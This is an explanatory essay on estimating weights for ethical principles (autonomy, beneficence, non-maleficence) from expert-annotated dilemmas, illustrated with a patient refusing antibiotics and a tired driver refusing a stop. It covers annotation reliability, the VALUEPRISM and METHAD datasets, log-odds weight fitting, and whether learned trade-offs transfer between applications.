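# Learning how to weigh ethical principles from annotated cases, and whether the result carries over to other applications

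## What it means to weigh ethical principles

Weighing ethical principles means deciding which of several moral considerations should prevail when they favour different actions. The textbook example is a competent adult patient who refuses a treatment that would help. Concern for the patient's health favours continuing to urge the treatment, while respect for the patient's choice favours accepting the refusal. Doctors settle such cases every day without a formula, but people who build or audit decision software usually need something more explicit. Some collect cases that experts have already judged and infer from the judgements how much each consideration counts. It is not obvious that this can work, or that a trade-off learned in one application, such as medicine, still holds in another, such as driving.

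Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give a precise version of the refusal. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he turns down an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicines. His healthcare worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind, but forcing the drug on him is not one of the options.

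A principle is a consideration that counts for or against an action, and three principles apply here. Beneficence, or benefiting the patient, supports trying again because the drug would greatly improve his life. Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, also supports trying again because he will otherwise probably die. Autonomy supports accepting his decision. Anderson and colleagues judge that the worker should accept the patient's decision because it is fully autonomous: he understands what will happen, nobody is pressuring him, and neither pain nor a passing fear is distorting his judgement.

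### Principles without a ranking

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard form to the idea that a consideration can be outweighed and still have real force. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) used the term "prima facie duty" for a feature of an act, such as the fact that it keeps a promise, that would make the act a duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. A prima facie principle is binding unless a conflicting principle outweighs it in the particular case. Ross apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that may turn out false. The worker who accepts the refusal still has a genuine reason to save the patient's life, even though that reason is outweighed.

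Ross's list had seven entries: fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence. He did not consider the list final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five as basic, because Ross came to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence.

An example with numbers shows why Ross wanted several duties instead of one. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. If total good were all that mattered, we would have a duty to break it. Ross thought that hardly anybody believes this, and that only a much larger gap would justify breaking the promise. So the promise has some weight of its own, but Ross did not say how much. He considered non-maleficence "more binding" than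 beneficence, but thought there were no general rules for comparing the duties. He likened reaching a verdict to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody deduces from its separate merits and faults. Critics such as John Rawls found this unsatisfying. Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called such a view "half a conception" because it lacks rules for deciding between principles when they conflict.

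Medical ethics also weighs several principles against each other without a rule for how to do it. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy, and justice in the distribution of care. Shea (2019) recounts in *The “Four Principles” at 40* that the two disagreed about which general moral theory was true but thought the rival theories supported the same four principles. Reichlin (2026), in *Etica dei principi?*, describes how their approach continues Ross's and draws on Rawls and William Frankena.

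The four principles are not ranked. Some early readers took autonomy to be the tiebreaker, but Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, reports that defenders of the approach have largely dropped that reading, partly because it looked like an Anglo-American preference presented as universal. Other ethicists want a strict order, in which one fully satisfies the top principle before considering the next. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, cites Tristram Engelhardt, who puts autonomy above beneficence.

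No strict ranking of the three principles fits the verdicts on both the religious patient and another case from Anderson and colleagues. In the latter, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself against clear evidence that he has no cancer. Anderson and colleagues judge that the worker should try again to persuade him. If harm or benefit ranked first, the worker would also have to keep pressing the religious patient, contrary to the verdict in that case. Ranking autonomy first would require the worker to accept the deluded man's refusal, provided that even a muddled refusal carries some weight as an exercise of autonomy.

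### Specification and balancing

Beauchamp and Childress handle conflicts between principles through specification and balancing. Specification means stating what a principle requires in a particular context. Braus quotes their example, in which "respect autonomy" becomes an instruction to follow a competent patient's advance directives once the patient is no longer competent. Balancing means deciding which principle takes priority when two still conflict. In their example, a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent each need is, whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could step in. If the patient is likely to die without her, she stays.

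*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) summarises six conditions that Beauchamp and Childress attach to balancing ethical principles. The principle that wins must have the stronger justification, overriding the other must have a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and there must be no morally preferable alternative. The decision-maker must also infringe the losing principle as little as possible, minimise the bad effects and treat everyone affected impartially. These conditions exclude careless trade-offs but don't determine how much weight each principle should get. Sanderson and colleagues concede that two teams of developers could follow all six and still resolve the same conflict differently.

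Specification adds clauses to ethical principles to keep them from conflicting, but whoever chooses the clauses must still decide how the principles trade off. Furlan raises this objection, and it seems right. Furlan's example is a patient who refuses beneficial treatment. If we add clauses about competence to the autonomy principle, and clauses about the size and certainty of the benefit to the benefit principle, the two might no longer conflict. But whoever writes "offer beneficial treatment, except where a competent patient refuses it" has already decided that autonomy takes priority.

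### The refusal in numbers

An annotated case is a described situation with its options, tags for how each option bears on each principle, and usually a verdict, meaning the option that an annotator or panel judged right. A tag is a label or number for how far an option satisfies or violates a principle. Anderson and colleagues use whole numbers from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction), and the antibiotic case comes out like this:

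| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The −2 under harm means that accepting the refusal will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Trying again scores only −1 on autonomy, because asking a second time is much less severe than forcing treatment on someone. The bottom row is the difference vector, which is one option's tags minus the other's for each principle. Its last entry, the autonomy difference, is 3 in this kind of dilemma when the refusal is fully autonomous and 2 when it isn't, so the religious patient and the deluded one differ by only one point.

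Tagging a case already involves ethical judgment. The annotator combines how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects into a single number, and must rely on some view of what is good for people to do so. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that specifying and balancing both depend on such a view, and that the four principles do not supply one. The patient might deny that dying faithful to his beliefs is a severe harm, and an annotator who agreed with him would enter a different number.

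A weight is a number for how much one unit of a principle counts towards the verdict. Multiply each difference by its weight, add up, and accept the refusal if the total is positive:

score = (−4 × harm weight) + (−4 × benefit weight) + (3 × autonomy weight)

If all three weights are 1, the score is −5, which means the worker should try again, contrary to the verdict. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the score is −4 − 4 + 9 = +1, and the worker should accept. Weights of 2, 1 and 5, which respect Ross's view that harm matters more than benefit, give +3 and the same answer. In general, the autonomy weight has to be more than four thirds of the sum of the other two. One verdict therefore rules out some weights but leaves infinitely many others. Further verdicts rule out more, and sometimes no weights fit them all.

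A rule set does the same job by using explicit conditions on the tags to determine which option is preferable. Anderson and colleagues' program, MedEthEx, learned rules that in effect require the worker to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker accepts it.

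The weights and the rule give the same answer for this patient, but they would differ in a worse case. Under the rule, no amount of harm can overturn a fully autonomous refusal. Under the weights 1, 1 and 3, enough harm can. If someone extended the scale so that the harm difference reached −6, the score would fall to −1 and the worker should try again. Nobody could tell from the antibiotic case alone which behaviour is correct.

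### Why start from cases

The main attraction of learning from cases is that plenty of people could say what to do about the antibiotic, even though hardly anyone could say offhand whether autonomy counts three times as much as harm, or even what that question means. The approach has some support from practice. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked with a commission that the United States Congress set up in the 1970s to study the ethics of research on human subjects. According to a review of their book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they came away convinced that going straight to cases gets better results than applying general principles. This was their impression as participants, and nobody there was measuring agreement.

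Anderson and colleagues built their method on the same hope. They collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree, use machine learning to extract a general rule, then test the rule on further cases and revise it where it conflicts with ethicists' judgement. This is a mechanised form of what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements about cases. They chose medicine partly because they think its ethicists agree more than those in other applied fields. They say the system can learn only as far as the experts agree, so disagreement among annotators limits whatever relies on the learned rule.

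Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science, and that people recognise particular acts as right before they arrive at general principles, which favours learning from cases. But Ross also thought the principles certain and verdicts about particular acts only probable, so a method that fits weights to verdicts relies on the less certain of the two. This doesn't rule the method out, since most sciences also work from fallible observations, but the weights can be no more secure than the verdicts behind them. Furlan quotes Jonathan Dancy's more radical view that a reason's weight depends on its context and can't be predicted from one case to another.

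### Three things called transfer

Suppose a car detects that its driver is tired and recommends a stop. The driver understands the risk and declines. The car can accept the refusal or ask again. The clinic, where someone learned the trade-off, is the source application, and the car, where someone wants to use it, is the target application. Transfer from one to the other can mean three different things.

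One way to carry the result over is to reuse the method. The car's builders collect driving cases, have experts tag and judge them, and estimate new weights or rules from those cases, which is known as refitting. They don't use any conclusions about the clinic.

One could also reuse the learned weights or rules themselves. Suppose accepting the driver's refusal differs from asking again by −4 on harm, 0 on benefit (a stop would not improve the driver's life much) and +3 on autonomy. The weights 1, 1 and 3 give −4 + 0 + 9 = +5, which means accepting the refusal, and the medical rule gives the same answer. This reuse is risky because nothing in the arithmetic shows that harm now affects different people. In the clinic, the harm tag covered harm to the patient who was refusing, but a tired driver may kill someone in the next lane who had no part in the refusal.

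The remaining possibility is to rely on a trained model's behaviour. The builders take a model that learned from medical dilemmas and have it judge driving cases directly. The model may not contain a weight for autonomy that anyone can inspect, so the evidence has to come from its judgments of driving cases.

Strictly, only reused weights, rules and behaviour count as transfer, because only they carry a learned trade-off to a new application. Success with one kind of reuse is poor evidence for another. For example, a method may work well in ten fields but produce different weights in each. Anderson and colleagues proposed trying their learned rule on other dilemmas involving the same three duties and, separately, trying their approach in fields such as law, business and journalism. They expected each field to have its own set of duties. Their 2006 results cover one type of medical dilemma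 and test neither kind of reuse.

Whether medical principles should apply outside medicine is disputed. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) reply to critics who hold that medical ethics is unique and not based on any wider morality. If the critics are right, there is little reason to expect anything learned from medical cases to apply to cars. The same principles may matter in both settings if Childress and Beauchamp are right, but this doesn't show that they matter in the same proportions. Sanderson and colleagues give a reason for caution: unlike medicine, AI development lacks common goals, a long professional history with well-described duties, and strong professional accountability.

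Three features of the target application affect how much a borrowed trade-off needs to change. Stakes are what people could gain or lose from a decision, including how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo the damage. Liability is the legal responsibility to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Oversight is a person's ability to monitor a system's decisions and to correct or stop them. Any of these may act as a modifier, a circumstance that raises or lowers the weight of a principle without itself favouring an option. For example, heavy traffic makes the risk of harm count for more, though it is not in itself a reason for or against respecting the driver's wishes.

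## Collecting and annotating the cases

Learning a trade-off from cases requires many of them. Someone has to decide where the cases come from, who judges them, what the annotators tag and what happens when they disagree. These choices limit which weights or rules can be learned. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it concerns only the method.

### Where cases and verdicts come from

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, a program that advises whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. As their source, they chose the decisions of clinical ethics committees, which advise hospital staff on difficult cases. They ruled out court judgments because judges rely on factors that have no bearing on medical ethics, and because the legal course isn't always the ethical one. They also ruled out surveys of the public because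 clinical decisions depend on more detail than a survey can convey.

The argument against surveys is weaker outside the clinic. METHAD requires 20 facts about each patient, but a researcher could describe in three lines the case of the tired driver who declines a stop. The people who share the road with that driver also have a fair claim to be surveyed.

Meier and colleagues took METHAD's 69 committee cases from published casebooks instead of their own hospital's files, because they wanted to avoid the habits of one region. Many of the books suggested a solution. Where they didn't, ethicists at the team's institute entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach.

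Textbook cases are convenient, but writers choose them for their teaching value, so they may include few ordinary conflicts. They also need a lot of work before anyone can fit weights to them. For example, in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 196 published dilemmas, mostly from research ethics, each with an expert's written opinion. Annotators would still have to convert each opinion into a verdict between two options and tag the principles involved.

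Researchers can also make new cases by altering real ones. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues plan to start from 75 real patients. Medical professionals in Barcelona will pick out the cases in which principles might conflict and identify the facts responsible. The researchers will then vary those facts to produce about 150 cases. Comparing two cases that differ in a single fact shows how that fact affects the judgment. Meier and colleagues similarly added copies of METHAD's cases with one input changed.

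### How VALUEPRISM built its 50 dilemmas

Language models can now write the cases. The best-documented example is VALUEPRISM, which Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* It combines 50 clinical dilemmas with a procedure for estimating how much weight a doctor or a language model gives to each of the four principles of medical ethics.

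OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote each draft from a case in the medical literature, changing the circumstances and adding a reason why the decision couldn't wait. Software discarded drafts that were too similar to cases already accepted. The model then criticised each remaining draft from several viewpoints, including those of a clinician and an ethics professor, and revised it once. In early trials, Chandak and colleagues instructed the model to fix every criticism, and it rewrote the cases so heavily that the clinical detail disappeared. They solved this by making the criticism optional.

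Next, the model tagged each option as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each principle, which count as +1, −1 and 0. A program rejected any case whose tags broke one of four constraints:

- The two options may not both promote the same principle or both violate it, because that principle would then give no reason to choose between them.
- At least two principles must be at stake.
- The options must conflict. Each promotes a different principle, or each violates a different one, or one option promotes a principle that the other violates.
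- Neither option may be plainly better, as when one has only promotions and the other only violations.

Chandak and colleagues added each constraint after the model kept producing a particular kind of useless case. The antibiotic refusal would pass all four constraints. Accepting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates the other two principles, and trying again does the reverse. Every case that passes requires giving up something on one principle to gain on another, whichever option is chosen.

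Physicians checked whether the dilemmas were believable, because the constraints can't show that. The automated stages let through 287 cases, and the physicians had time to review 110. One physician approved, edited or rejected each case, and then a second, who didn't know the first one's decision, approved or rejected it. The physicians rejected 60 of the 110. In some, the choice depended on medical evidence and hardly on values. In others, the patient's capacity to decide already settled the matter, the scenario was contrived, or the conflict didn't fit the four principles.

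Physicians also edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, typically changing 42% of the words in an edited description, and corrected the tags in 18. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might take up less of the reviewers' time. But every rejected case had already passed the automated checks, so a team without physician reviewers would not have known to reject it.

### How far annotators agree on tags

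Eight physicians later retagged the 50 cases without seeing the original tags, with two or three physicians per case. Two physicians who tagged the same case gave the same tag 59% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret alone because people who tag at random also agree sometimes. If nine tags in ten were neutral, two annotators who ignored the cases and tagged at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The version Chandak and colleagues used also counts a "promotes" tag against a "violates" tag as a bigger disagreement than "promotes" against "neutral".

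The eight physicians' alpha was 0.527, which means they disagreed a little under half as much as expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. The physicians had also helped build or approve the original cases, so outsiders might have agreed less.

In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. It was rare for one to think an option supported a principle and the other to think it violated it. Even the smaller kind of disagreement can reverse a verdict. Suppose one annotator thinks that asking the religious patient a second time slightly violates his autonomy (−1), and another thinks it leaves his autonomy untouched (0). The autonomy difference drops from 3 to 2. With weights of 1 for harm, 1 for benefit and 3 for autonomy, the score falls from +1 to −2, and the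 worker should now try again. Chandak and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they swapped in the new tags, which changed the top-ranked principle for 6 of the 12 language models they had measured.

### What to tag, and on what scale

Annotators have less to disagree about on a coarse scale, but the scale can miss the distinction that decides a case. On the Andersons' five-point scale, accepting a patient's refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. VALUEPRISM's annotators would probably mark both "promotes". If one case had a clear-headed patient and another a deluded one, with the same harm and benefit at stake, the two cases would then have identical tags but opposite verdicts, and no set of weights could fit both.

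Another option is to record plain facts first and leave the principles for later. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plan to collect both, in separate phases. First, a doctor or nurse who knows the diagnosis predicts how a treatment will change facts such as frailty, pain and expected survival. Then three others, who aren't told the diagnosis, judge whether each principle was promoted, demoted or not affected. They can also answer "don't know", which keeps some guesses out of the data. The researchers will then search for a formula that predicts these judgments from the facts. The paper describes a plan and has no results yet. Separating the phases is sensible because, when two people disagree about harm, it helps to know whether they expect different outcomes or define harm differently.

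The principle tags matter more for transfer than clinical features do. A frailty index is irrelevant to a car, but the car's builders can still ask whether an option harms somebody. Even so, a tag's definition may not fit the new application. VALUEPRISM's harm tag covers only foreseeable harm to the patient, so in the tired driver's case it would leave out harm to the person in the next lane.

### Whether people repeat their verdicts

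A verdict is a poor label if the same person would give a different one next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how stable such verdicts are by asking members of the public which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order.

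In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, which had 52 participants, three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were controversial. People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Only five participants never changed an answer. Across both studies, the researchers put the rate of changed answers to controversial pairs at roughly 10 to 18%.

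Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one controversial pair of patients, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers more often when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. We would expect this if people really are weighing things up, since a small disturbance can change a close decision.

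Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 to 83% of all possible pairs, depending on the type of model. More than half of the disagreement could come from having too few cases rather than from people changing their minds. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a model precisely.

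A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found that they changed 6 to 20% of their answers, with more changes when the patients' features favored different patients. The models' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent. Some people used fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had made up their minds, but their choices alone can't show which. This kind of consistency is usually called test–retest reliability, and *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that a changed answer counts against a measurement only if the thing measured stayed the same.

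In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rate them again about a week later. In each dilemma, one person's death would save five others. Between the two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint. Someone who collects verdicts should therefore trust which option people choose more than how strongly they rate it.

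For comparison, participants in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) gave the same answer to 80% of general survey questions two weeks apart. The comparable kidney figure is about 76%, which is how often a person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would give the same answer on any two occasions, if the answers are independent. Hard moral choices are thus about as repeatable as ordinary survey answers, or slightly less so, since survey questions often offer more than two answers.

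The kidney studies used lay people and invented patients, and doctors may be more consistent when they judge the same case again. VALUEPRISM can't show whether they are, because each of the 25 physicians on its panel judged each case once. Some of the disagreement among them may reflect inconsistency in individual physicians' judgments, which a second round would have revealed.

### Choosing the next case to label

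Expert time is scarce. VALUEPRISM's physicians each gave about an hour, unpaid. Active learning can save some of that time by having a program use the answers so far to choose the case whose verdict would be most informative.

The verdict in the antibiotic case fits an autonomy weight of either 3 or 6, if harm and benefit each have a weight of 1. An expert's verdict on a patient with the same harm and benefit differences, but an autonomy difference of 2, would eliminate one of these weights. A weight of 3 gives −4 − 4 + 6 = −2, so the worker should try again, while a weight of 6 gives −4 − 4 + 12 = +4, so the worker should accept. A patient with little at stake and a fully autonomous refusal, with differences of −1, −1 and +3, wouldn't help, because the worker should accept under either weight.

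*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two forms of active learning with picking cases at random, using simulated judges whose true weights were known. Active learning did better as long as the judge's weights stayed fixed. It could do worse than random choice when there were ten features to weigh and the judge changed their mind after 20 or 30 cases, because it had chosen cases based on answers that no longer held. It also gained little when the judge followed if–then rules and the program assumed weights. Random errors in the answers did less damage, at least for the better of the two methods, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the weights varied from one case to the next.

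Active learning, one of the two methods, deliberately seeks out the closest calls, which are the cases on which Boerstler and colleagues found people least consistent in the kidney results. A team using it should probably ask about those cases more than once, although the repeats offset some of the questions it saves. The team should also mix in some random cases. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that data gathered through active learning is tied to the model that selected it, which is a particular concern for anyone hoping to reuse the cases for another purpose.

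### The objection that labels are only opinions

A verdict may be consistent and still be wrong. When a pathologist labels a tissue sample as cancerous, a fact about the tissue determines whether the label is correct. Meier and colleagues make this comparison and admit that ethics rarely offers such a fact. They write that committee decisions "cannot be regarded as morally objective". A program trained on such labels learns what certain people think, and its builders need a further argument to claim that its verdicts are right.

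Unstable verdicts make the problem worse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if someone approves of an act one week and condemns the same act the next, the two judgments can't both be correct. Without an independent way to tell which is mistaken, we have little reason to trust either. Ross called considered moral convictions the data of ethics, but convictions that change like this would be unreliable data.

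The Andersons learn only from cases on which ethicists agree. This removes much of the noise, as the 99% consistency on easy kidney pairs suggests. But people can agree and be wrong, as when doctors widely agreed that they should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Consensus also tends to be strongest where one option is clearly better, and those cases are of little use for determining the exact weights. The antibiotic verdict is unusually useful because there is agreement on it even though a lot is at stake on both sides.

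Meier and colleagues have a more modest aim for METHAD, which is meant to reproduce the advice that ethics committees typically give. A label is correct if a committee would have given it. This position is the easiest to defend, since anyone can check it by putting new cases to real committees. It is also the hardest to apply to other settings, because they may have no equivalent of an ethics committee. No established body advises on whether a car should ask a tired driver twice, for example, so METHAD's labels have no obvious counterpart there.

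Chandak and colleagues preserve the disagreement among physicians by keeping each one's answers, so that others can analyse them separately or combine them. In 24 of their 50 cases, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians. A car still has to do one thing or the other, though, so whoever builds it must decide whose weights to use or how to combine them. None of these replies turns an opinion into a moral fact, but they do clarify whether a learned weight would represent expert consensus, committee practice, or the views of particular doctors.

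### Checks that reveal a bad case set

A useful first check is to count how often each pair of principles conflicts. In VALUEPRISM, autonomy opposes non-maleficence in 28 of the 50 cases, while justice opposes non-maleficence in only 12, so the cases offer less evidence about the second trade-off. Similarly, too few of METHAD's first cases depended on autonomy, and the program leaned towards treating competent patients against their will until Meier and colleagues added more such cases.

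Principles that always vary together are harder to spot. In the antibiotic case, harm and benefit both differ by −4. If their differences matched in every clinical case, weights of 1, 1 and 3 for harm, benefit and autonomy would always give the same score as weights of 2, 0 and 3, and more clinical cases could not distinguish between the two sets. But suppose the tired driver is too drowsy to decide clearly, so that the differences are −4 for harm, 0 for benefit and +2 for autonomy. The first set of weights gives −4 + 0 + 6 = +2, and the car accepts the refusal. The second gives −8 + 0 + 6 = −2, and the car asks again. Anyone who plans to reuse weights in another application should first check the source cases for such pairs of principles.

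Cases with identical tags and opposite verdicts are another warning sign. The judge may have wavered, the scale may be too coarse, or the annotators may have left out something that matters. Repeating some cases without telling the judge helps to identify wavering, and a second team of annotators can expose unreliable tags. Changing some tags on purpose also helps to show how much the estimated weights depend on them. When Chandak and colleagues reset 5% of the non-neutral tags to neutral, the weights moved by 2.3 percentage points on average, and when they reset 30%, the weights moved by 7.5.

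A missing consideration is the most dangerous fault because the cases can look perfectly consistent without it. Meier and colleagues give the example of a program with no input for a treatment's damage to quality of life, which would learn to recommend any treatment that extended life enough, including one that added a year of excruciating pain. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guard against this by letting medical professionals name relevant facts in their own words before the list is final. For the car, asking a few drivers and pedestrians the same open question would probably bring up the person in the next lane.

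## Estimating numerical weights from verdicts

A single verdict is consistent with infinitely many weights, so it helps to collect more cases and count how many people choose each option. If 95 out of 100 doctors would accept a patient's refusal, autonomy probably outweighs the competing principles by a wide margin in that case. A 55–45 split suggests that autonomy outweighs them only slightly. The usual method estimates weights from these percentages.

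### The log-odds model

A score like the one in the antibiotic example can be any number, but a percentage must be between 0 and 100. Log-odds avoid this mismatch because they can also be any number. The odds of an option are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even split has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. If 73% of people choose one of two options, its odds are 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7, and its log-odds are about 1. The other option has log-odds of about −1.

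The model sets the log-odds equal to the score:

log-odds of option 1 = (benefit weight × benefit difference) + (harm weight × harm difference) + (autonomy weight × autonomy difference)

Each difference is option 1's tag minus option 2's. There is no constant term, so two options with identical tags get 50% each.

The equation follows from a model of contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the model, each option has a positive strength, and option 1's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The odds that option 1 wins are therefore its strength divided by option 2's. If each option's strength is e raised to the sum of its weighted tags, dividing the strengths subtracts the exponents. The log-odds are then option 1's weighted total minus option 2's, which is the score. Boerstler and colleagues used the same equation for their kidney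 choices, with features such as years of life gained in place of principles.

The model assumes that two steps of benefit count exactly twice as much as one, and that a step always counts the same, whatever else is at stake. These are strong assumptions. Some consistent sets of verdicts violate them, and no weights can reproduce those verdicts.

The model also predicts that people waver most when the score is near zero, as they did on the kidney pairs. For the controversial pairs, the rank correlation between a person's consistency and the gap between the two patients' scores was 0.54. Part of this correlation arises because Boerstler and colleagues also used the repeated pairs to estimate the weights. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem in their later study by leaving the repeated pairs out of the estimate.

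### Three percentages, three weights

Suppose a clinic asks 100 clinicians about patients who refuse treatment. Option 1 is to try again to persuade the patient, and option 2 is to accept the refusal. Trying again always lowers autonomy by one step, but its benefit varies from case to case. The percentages are invented.

| Gain from trying again | Clinicians who would try again | Log-odds | Equation for the weights |
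|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit +1 | 27% | −1 | benefit − autonomy = −1 |
| Harm avoidance +1 | 38% | −0.5 | harm − autonomy = −0.5 |
| Benefit +2 | 50% | 0 | (2 × benefit) − autonomy = 0 |

The bottom equation makes the autonomy weight twice the benefit weight. Substituting that into the top equation gives a benefit weight of 1 and an autonomy weight of 2. The harm weight is 1.5, half a point below the autonomy weight.

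Without the 50% case, we would know only that autonomy's weight exceeds benefit's by 1 and harm's by 0.5. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for benefit, harm and autonomy would fit, but so would 5, 5.5 and 6. In both remaining cases, trying again gains one step and loses one, so any amount added to all three weights cancels out. In the 50% case, trying again gains two steps and loses one, so the added amount doesn't cancel and the weights can be determined.

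The ambiguity matters when someone uses the weights to predict a new case. Suppose trying again would gain one step of benefit and one of harm avoidance, and again lose one step of autonomy. The weights 1, 1.5 and 2 give 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. The odds are e to the power 0.5, or 1.65, so the model predicts that 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or 62%, of the clinicians would try again. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 the prediction is 38%, and with 5, 5.5 and 6 it is 99%. Anyone who plans to take weights from a clinic to a car therefore needs clinical cases that include some with unequal gains and losses.

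Fitted weights also imply a consistent order. Most of these clinicians favour a step of autonomy over a step of harm avoidance, with log-odds of 0.5, and the weights predict the same log-odds for harm avoidance over benefit. The log-odds for autonomy over benefit must then be 1, which matches the 27% in the table. If most people preferred autonomy to harm avoidance, harm avoidance to benefit, and benefit to autonomy, no weights could fit. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test for such cycles in the choices of five language models. The test takes each model's choice probabilities for 21 trade-offs between moral principles, at six levels of severity, and looks for sets of three that contradict any single ranking.

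### What the size of a weight means

Multiplying the earlier weights of 1, 1 and 3 by ten would not have changed any verdict, because only the sign of the score mattered. In the log-odds model, the size of the score also matters. Weights of 2, 3 and 4 have the same proportions as 1, 1.5 and 2, but they predict that 12% of clinicians would try again for one step of benefit, instead of 27%. Larger weights predict more agreement among clinicians, so a fitted weight reflects both how much a principle matters and how uniformly people apply it.

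This makes unanimous verdicts a problem. Suppose that all 100 clinicians agreed on every case and that some set of weights gave the same verdicts. Each doubling of those weights would bring the predictions closer to 100%, so no finite weights would fit best. The Andersons learn only from cases on which ethicists agree, which suits a method that looks for rules but leaves out the disagreement needed to estimate weights this way.

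Weights also depend on the scale of the tags. On the Andersons' five-point scale, the antibiotic case's differences of −4, −4 and +3 for harm, benefit and autonomy give a score of −6 − 4 + 6 = −4 with the clinic weights, so fewer than 2% of the clinicians would accept the refusal. On VALUEPRISM's coarser scale, the differences would be −2, −2 and +2, giving a score of −1, and 27% would accept it. These imaginary clinicians mostly disagree with the Andersons' verdict on both scales, but the size of the majority changes, so reusing weights with tags from a different scale is a mistake even within one hospital.

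Real data sets contain more cases than weights, so no set of weights matches every percentage exactly. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. Of 100 people, 63 would give a kidney to patient A over B, 72 to A over C, and 58 to B over C. The best-fitting strengths are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which imply 64%, 71% and 59%. Raising B's strength would bring the A-over-B figure closer to the data but push the B-over-C figure further away. Software resolves this by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

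### How VALUEPRISM turns weights into percentages

Chandak and colleagues fitted the log-odds model to the VALUEPRISM answers of their 25 physicians, all practising in the United States, and of 12 language models. This gave four weights for each physician, each model and the physicians as a group. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient. Neither the physicians nor the models saw the tags. For a language model, the percentage for each dilemma is the share of its ten answers that favoured option 1. For the group, it is the share of the 25 physicians who did.

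To compare one set of weights with another, they converted each into percentage shares with the softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 100%:

share = e^(weight ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of e^(weight ÷ temperature) over all the principles

The temperature is a number the researcher chooses, and a low one gives most of the total to the largest weight. With the clinic weights and a temperature of 1, the three powers of e are 2.72, 4.48 and 7.39, which add up to 14.59. Autonomy's share is 7.39 ÷ 14.59, or 51%. With the temperature of 0.262 that Chandak and colleagues used, autonomy's share would be 85%.

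| Conversion of the weights 1, 1.5 and 2 | Benefit | Harm avoidance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight divided by their sum | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 19% | 31% | 51% |
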